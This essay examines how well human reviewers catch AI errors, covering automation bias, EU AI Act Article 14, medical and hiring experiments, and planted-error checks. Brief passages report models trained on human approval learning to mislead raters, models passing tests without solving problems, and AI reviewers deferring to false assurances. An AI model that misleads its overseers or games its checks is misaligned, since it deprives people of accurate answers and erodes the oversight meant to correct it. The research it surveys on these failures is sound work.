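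Planting errors means deceiving people, so researchers need consent and an ethics committee's approval. They can't give a false drug dose to someone who might take it. Bean and colleagues avoided this danger by using invented patients, which made their study somewhat less realistic. When the stakes are lower, researchers could tell participants that the chatbot may make mistakes, as it does in ordinary use, and correct each planted error before anybody acts on it. They could still measure whether participants doubted or checked the chatbot's answers, but they would have to ask participants what they intended to do instead of observing what they did.

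Companies could instead have experts grade a sample of real answers and ask the users what they did with those answers. This involves no deception, but once a company knows that a tenant has received a wrong answer, it can hardly withhold the correction to see whether she pays.

### What a court could learn

A good test would give a court evidence about the product in dispute, such as how many people believed a false accusation with and without the company's disclaimer. This comparison would be especially useful in the EU, because *Compass Banca* requires proof about the particular practice.

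Testing chatbots together with their users could also provide the kind of evidence about fault that Walters lacked. If a test showed that putting sources beside each claim cost little and halved the number of errors users accepted, a plaintiff could point to a specific improvement that the company had failed to make. A company that had tested several designs and shipped the safest would have a much stronger case that it had been careful than one that only printed a warning.

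The court would have to check that the test matched the case. A test of a 2026 chatbot is weak evidence of what someone saw in 2023, and results for medical questions may not apply to accusations of embezzlement. No test could establish what a particular reader believed. If 70% of participants accepted a similar error, that makes it more plausible that the plaintiff did too, but the other side could still show that she was among the 30% who did not.

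Companies may be reluctant to produce such evidence. An internal test showing that users ignore the warning would help a plaintiff prove that the company knew this, while a company that never ran the test could claim it didn't know. Lawmakers could remove this incentive to avoid testing by requiring the test for widely used chatbots, or by having a public body run it and publish the results.

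## What oversight by human checking can be expected to catch

An organisation that doesn't want to rely on users to catch a chatbot's errors can pay somebody to check the chatbot's output first. Suppose the tenant's council uses a chatbot to draft replies to tenants, and a housing officer has to approve each one before it goes out. The officer knows housing law, has the statute to hand and checks drafts as part of her job, so she should be much better than the tenant at catching errors. But she also has a long queue of drafts, and nearly all of them are fine.

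Many rules on AI depend on someone in the officer's position. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but rarely cite evidence that they can.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The most prominent of these rules is now Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware"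 of automation bias.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment in July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. For AI in regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

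### Why awareness may not be enough

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that making people aware of the bias will correct it. A provider could treat the duty as a requirement to notify, and put a sentence about automation bias in the manual. The housing officer would then have a warning like the grey line under the tenant's chat, and there is little reason to expect it to work better on her.

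The causes of automation bias include tiredness, workload, poor training, confusing screens and a lack of accountability. The provider controls the screen and the manual, but the council decides how many drafts the officer reviews in a day. Article 14 nevertheless places the duty on providers. Article 26 requires the organisations that use a system to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could plausibly interpret Article 26 to cover it.

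A breach would also be hard to prove. If the officer approves one wrong draft, she may have been biased or made an ordinary mistake, and psychologists usually need many decisions to tell the difference. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look at records such as the time stamps on approvals. Sixty approvals in ten minutes would suggest that she barely checked the drafts.

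Sometimes nobody can say which decisions were wrong. In one example from the research literature, a hiring tool's provider treats the results as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. The tool picks four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The overseer could reasonably let this stand, since picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. An investigator would have to establish that the selection was unfair before showing that the overseer had deferred to the tool.

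Green goes further and argues that most research suggests people can't reliably perform any of the oversight functions that the policies assign to them. In Green's view, the policies therefore do harm, because they make faulty algorithms look safe and let agencies blame junior staff for the results. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval.

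A reviewer who "can't reliably" catch errors may still catch some, and some of those may be well worth catching. But Green is right that the burden of proof should fall on the agency. An agency that says a human will check the output is making a prediction about that human, much as the Georgia court did about ChatGPT's readers, and the agency is far better placed than a court to test its prediction.

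### Doctors who received faulty advice

The best evidence about trained reviewers comes from medicine. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult sound recommendations from GPT-4o, and the other half could consult ones with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted the recommendations.

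Doctors given only sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors given faulty advice on three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That is an average over all six cases, so if the groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the difference on the other three was about 28 points.

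These doctors had far more warning of the problem than a line in a manual would give. The trial doesn't show that the course was useless, because every participant took it, and untrained doctors might have done worse. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors whose advice was half faulty would have done better without it.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) allows for doctors who would have made the AI's mistake without it. Thirteen family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them but displayed its suggestions in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% if they couldn't.

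So most of the agreement with wrong suggestions would have happened anyway. The remaining 17 points are a sign of overreliance, but with so few doctors, the difference could be due to chance. Seeing the suggestions also raised the share of cases in which a correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%. (One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.)

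Experience reduces the effect of wrong AI suggestions on human checkers but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

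### When a wrong answer comes with a source

Professional reviewers usually have sources to check an answer against. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how doctors use such sources. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology answered 16 questions each. After answering each question, they saw an AI system's answer with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each source supported the AI's answer, then kept or changed their own.

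The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. On Schemmer and colleagues' measures, they adopted the AI's right answer in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and kept their own right answer in 64.6% of the cases where the AI was wrong.

The second figure combines two very different results. When the doctors thought that none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These doctors had more or less followed the advice in every disclaimer by noticing the source, opening it and considering its contents, but two-thirds of them still ended up with the wrong answer.

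The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the sources at random. A doctor whom the AI had already persuaded might have seen support in a vague source, so some of the apparent support may have been a result of persuasion rather than a cause of it. Either way, a record that the doctor "reviewed the cited evidence" would be the same for the 23 cases that went well and the 15 that went badly.

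### Reviewers who did better

Some reviewers catch most errors. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a trial of an AI system for heart patients, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. They usually identified the hallucinations, and the cardiologists and the AI together made fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as assuming a patient's sex. Because the 6.5% figure is based on the cardiologists' reports, it may leave out errors they missed.

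*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that clinicians, mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they trusted these less on average than the right ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, specialists doing a familiar task, who relied little on AI advice of any kind. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, likewise found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice.

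Relying too little on AI can also lead to errors. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians who at first disagreed with the AI rejected its recommendation in 104 of 499 cases. Their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of those 104 cases (31.7%), compared with 95.9% of the cases in which they accepted the recommendation. An employer who urged these clinicians to be more sceptical of the AI might well have made their diagnoses less accurate.

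### Recruiters, raters and people who supervise coding agents

The AI Act classes hiring as a high-risk use. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with one that had no racial preference, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people favoured that group too, in up to 90% of their decisions. The participants were members of the public playing recruiters, and professionals who answer to a legal department might be more careful.

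Bias is particularly hard for a reviewer to catch because each recommendation can look sensible by itself. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an online experiment with 260 people, about 60% of those who saw biased recommendations didn't notice the bias when the researchers asked about it. But people changed the biased scores more than the unbiased ones, so some of them corrected for the bias without being able to identify it.

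AI companies also use human checkers to train models. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers that get good ratings. Training can therefore reward the kinds of errors that raters miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval made models no better at answering questions about long texts or writing programs, but raters with three to ten minutes per answer approved wrong answers more often. The increase was about 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs.

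The experiment used only two tasks, hurried raters and models that are small by today's standards, so it shows that training on approval can have this effect, but not that it usually does. Developers have since relied more on rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. These rewards don't depend on human raters, but no program can grade an answer to a tenant's question. A model can also learn to pass the tests without solving the problem.

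Coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, require a different kind of checking. The agent asks for permission before certain actions, such as deleting a file, and the programmer clicks to approve. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that new users of its coding agent let it approve its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped checking every step and started watching for signs of trouble, which could be a sensible use of their attention. Usage data alone can't show whether they caught more or fewer of the harmful actions.

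### Why one catch rate does not fit every reviewer

These results vary too much for a single figure to describe what human oversight catches. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) concludes that automation bias varies with the task, the design of the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work.

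That finding applies to the housing officer. If approving a draft takes one click, but rejecting it means writing the reply herself and explaining why, she has an incentive to find nothing wrong. The council could fix this cheaply by making the two choices equally easy.

The rarity of errors also matters. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport baggage screeners look for weapons. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In most of the medical studies, doctors received wrong advice far more often than they would from a good system. If rarity affects doctors in the same way, they would miss an even larger share of the errors in practice, although they would encounter fewer of them.

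### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose the chatbot drafts 1,000 replies, 20 of them contain an error, and the officer catches 40%. She stops 8 errors and lets 12 through. The council now adds a second officer who is equally good. If the second officer reviews the drafts without knowing what the first one decided, she catches 40% of the remaining 12:

$$20\times(1-0.4)\times(1-0.4)=7.2$$

But if she sees that a colleague has already approved a draft, she may assume that it is fine. Suppose she then catches only 10% of what is left:

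$$20\times(1-0.4)\times(1-0.1)=10.8$$

The council pays for the second officer's time in both cases, but she stops 4.8 more errors in the first case and only 1.2 more in the second.

Even 7.2 is probably too hopeful, because that figure depends on every error being equally easy to find. Suppose instead that ten of the errors are easy, and each officer catches 70% of them, while the other ten are hard, and each officer catches 10%. The first officer still catches 8 of the 20, leaving 3 easy errors and 9 hard ones. The second catches 2.1 of the easy ones and 0.9 of the hard ones, so 9 errors remain. More errors remain than before because both officers tend to miss the hard ones, even though they work separately.

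| Arrangement | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 8 | 12 |
| Two officers, working separately, all errors equally hard | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| Two officers, working separately, half the errors hard | 11 | 9 |
| Two officers, the second sees the first one's approval | 9.2 | 10.8 |

The AI Act's rule on biometric matches therefore depends a good deal on the word "separately". Article 14 doesn't specify whether the second person may know what the first one concluded. An organisation that wants the benefit of two reviewers should withhold the first reviewer's conclusion from the second.

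Reviewers also reject good drafts. If each officer wrongly rejects 5% of them, the first rejects 49 of the 980 sound replies. A second officer, checking separately, rejects about 47 more while catching 4.8 more errors. The second check is hard to justify if those errors are trivial, but worthwhile if some of them would lead to a tenant losing her home.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

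Reviewers can reach their own conclusion before they look at the AI's. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, summarise earlier research in which this reduced people's overreliance. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people matching photographs of faces were much less accurate when the AI was wrong. The paper recommends more research on giving the AI's view only as a second opinion, and calls the existing evidence for this preliminary.

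The doctors in the dermatology study all answered first, and many still gave up right answers when a source seemed to support the AI. So a reviewer who decides first has an answer of her own to defend, but may still give it up when it is right.

If the officer has to write her own reply before she sees the chatbot's draft, the chatbot saves her almost no time. It would be quicker for her to settle only the most important point first. She could read the tenant's question, enter "sixty days" in a box, and then open the draft. If the draft gives thirty, the software can flag the conflict, so she doesn't have to spot it herself.

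### Planted errors with feedback

The council can also put known errors into the officer's queue and tell her afterwards which ones she missed. Airport security staff have long had fake threats inserted into their X-ray images. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find rare targets. Feedback combined with money also helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject wrong answers.

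Planted errors also let the council estimate what share of errors the officer misses, which may be their more valuable use. Without them, the council knows only how many she caught. If it plants 50 and she catches 20, her catch rate is about 40%, give or take 14 percentage points. Green wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence, and it would help an expert witness under Article 14 far more than time stamps would.

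Planting errors has modest drawbacks. Somebody has to write plausible errors, and the software must remove every one before a reply goes out. The officer may resent the planted errors or learn to recognise them. If they are easier to spot than the chatbot's own errors, the measured catch rate will overstate how many of the chatbot's errors the officer catches.

### Fewer reviews, done properly

Green also notes that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Ibrahim and colleagues similarly note that people may default to accepting an output without verifying it when a task demands more attention than they have to give. Being conscientious does not remove either problem.

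Suppose the officer has 50 hours to check the 1,000 drafts, or three minutes each, and catches 40% of the errors. The council could instead give her only the 250 riskiest drafts, such as those about evictions or deadlines, with twelve minutes for each. Suppose she then catches 80% of the errors in those drafts.

If the 250 drafts contain 16 of the 20 errors, she catches 12.8 and leaves 7.2, so she does as well as two separate officers would, for half the cost. If they contain only 8, she catches 6.4 and leaves 13.6, which is worse than before. On these figures, the selection has to include more than half of the errors to be worthwhile. The council can check this by having someone carefully review a random sample of the drafts left out of the selection.

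Software can also reduce the load by making some mistakes harmless. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that running its coding agent in a restricted environment, where it could touch only certain files and websites, cut permission requests to programmers by 84% in the company's own use. But the restrictions have to be right, because nobody is checking what happens inside them.

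### Evidence that is quick to verify

According to Liu and Gao's summary of the research, explanations can increase overreliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem from scratch. For example, a draft about a tenancy notice period meets that condition if it quotes and links to the sentence in the statute that sets the period, but not if it offers three paragraphs of reasoning about tenancy law.

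In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors misled by a model's biased response did no better after they saw its reasoning, presumably because the reasoning supported the same wrong answer. A model's account of its own reasoning will seldom contradict its answer, as an independent source can.

The dermatology study shows the limit of this approach, which is that a source can seem to support a claim when it doesn't. The officer would need to see enough of the statute to notice that the quoted sentence applies to a different kind of tenancy, and the more context she has to read, the longer the check takes.

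### AI assistance for the reviewer

Another AI system can point the reviewer to the doubtful answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 doctors who had trained in using AI. As in the earlier trial, they had six cases, three with faulty ChatGPT recommendations. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The accuracy rating was the average from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

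The result is encouraging and fits the earlier finding that warnings about a specific answer work better than standing notices, but the true effect could be from about 1 to 14 points. The doctors received both the traffic light and the general accuracy figure, so the trial can't separate their effects. The light will also be green when all three models share ChatGPT's mistake.

AI reviewers can also defer too much. Liu and Gao had language models look for security holes in computer code, with notes from an automatic code-analysis program, some of which were false. When a note falsely stated that a safety check was present, the share of real holes the models found fell by up to 19 percentage points. Notes falsely stating that a check was missing did much less harm, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

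A human reviewer might easily make the same mistake, because she would investigate an alarm but could take an assurance as a reason to move on. Instructions in the models' prompts, such as treating the assurances as claims to verify, didn't reliably help. Having one model check each note against the code in a separate step before giving a verdict raised its accuracy by 12 points when the assurances were false. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance.

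If the council adds an AI checker that catches half of the errors the officer misses, the number of wrong replies that reach tenants falls from 12 to 6. But the officer may relax once she knows the checker is there. If her own catch rate drops from 40% to 20%, she misses 16 errors, the checker catches half of them, and 8 reach tenants. That is still fewer than 12, but the council would lose a third of the improvement it expected, and it wouldn't know this unless it kept planting errors.
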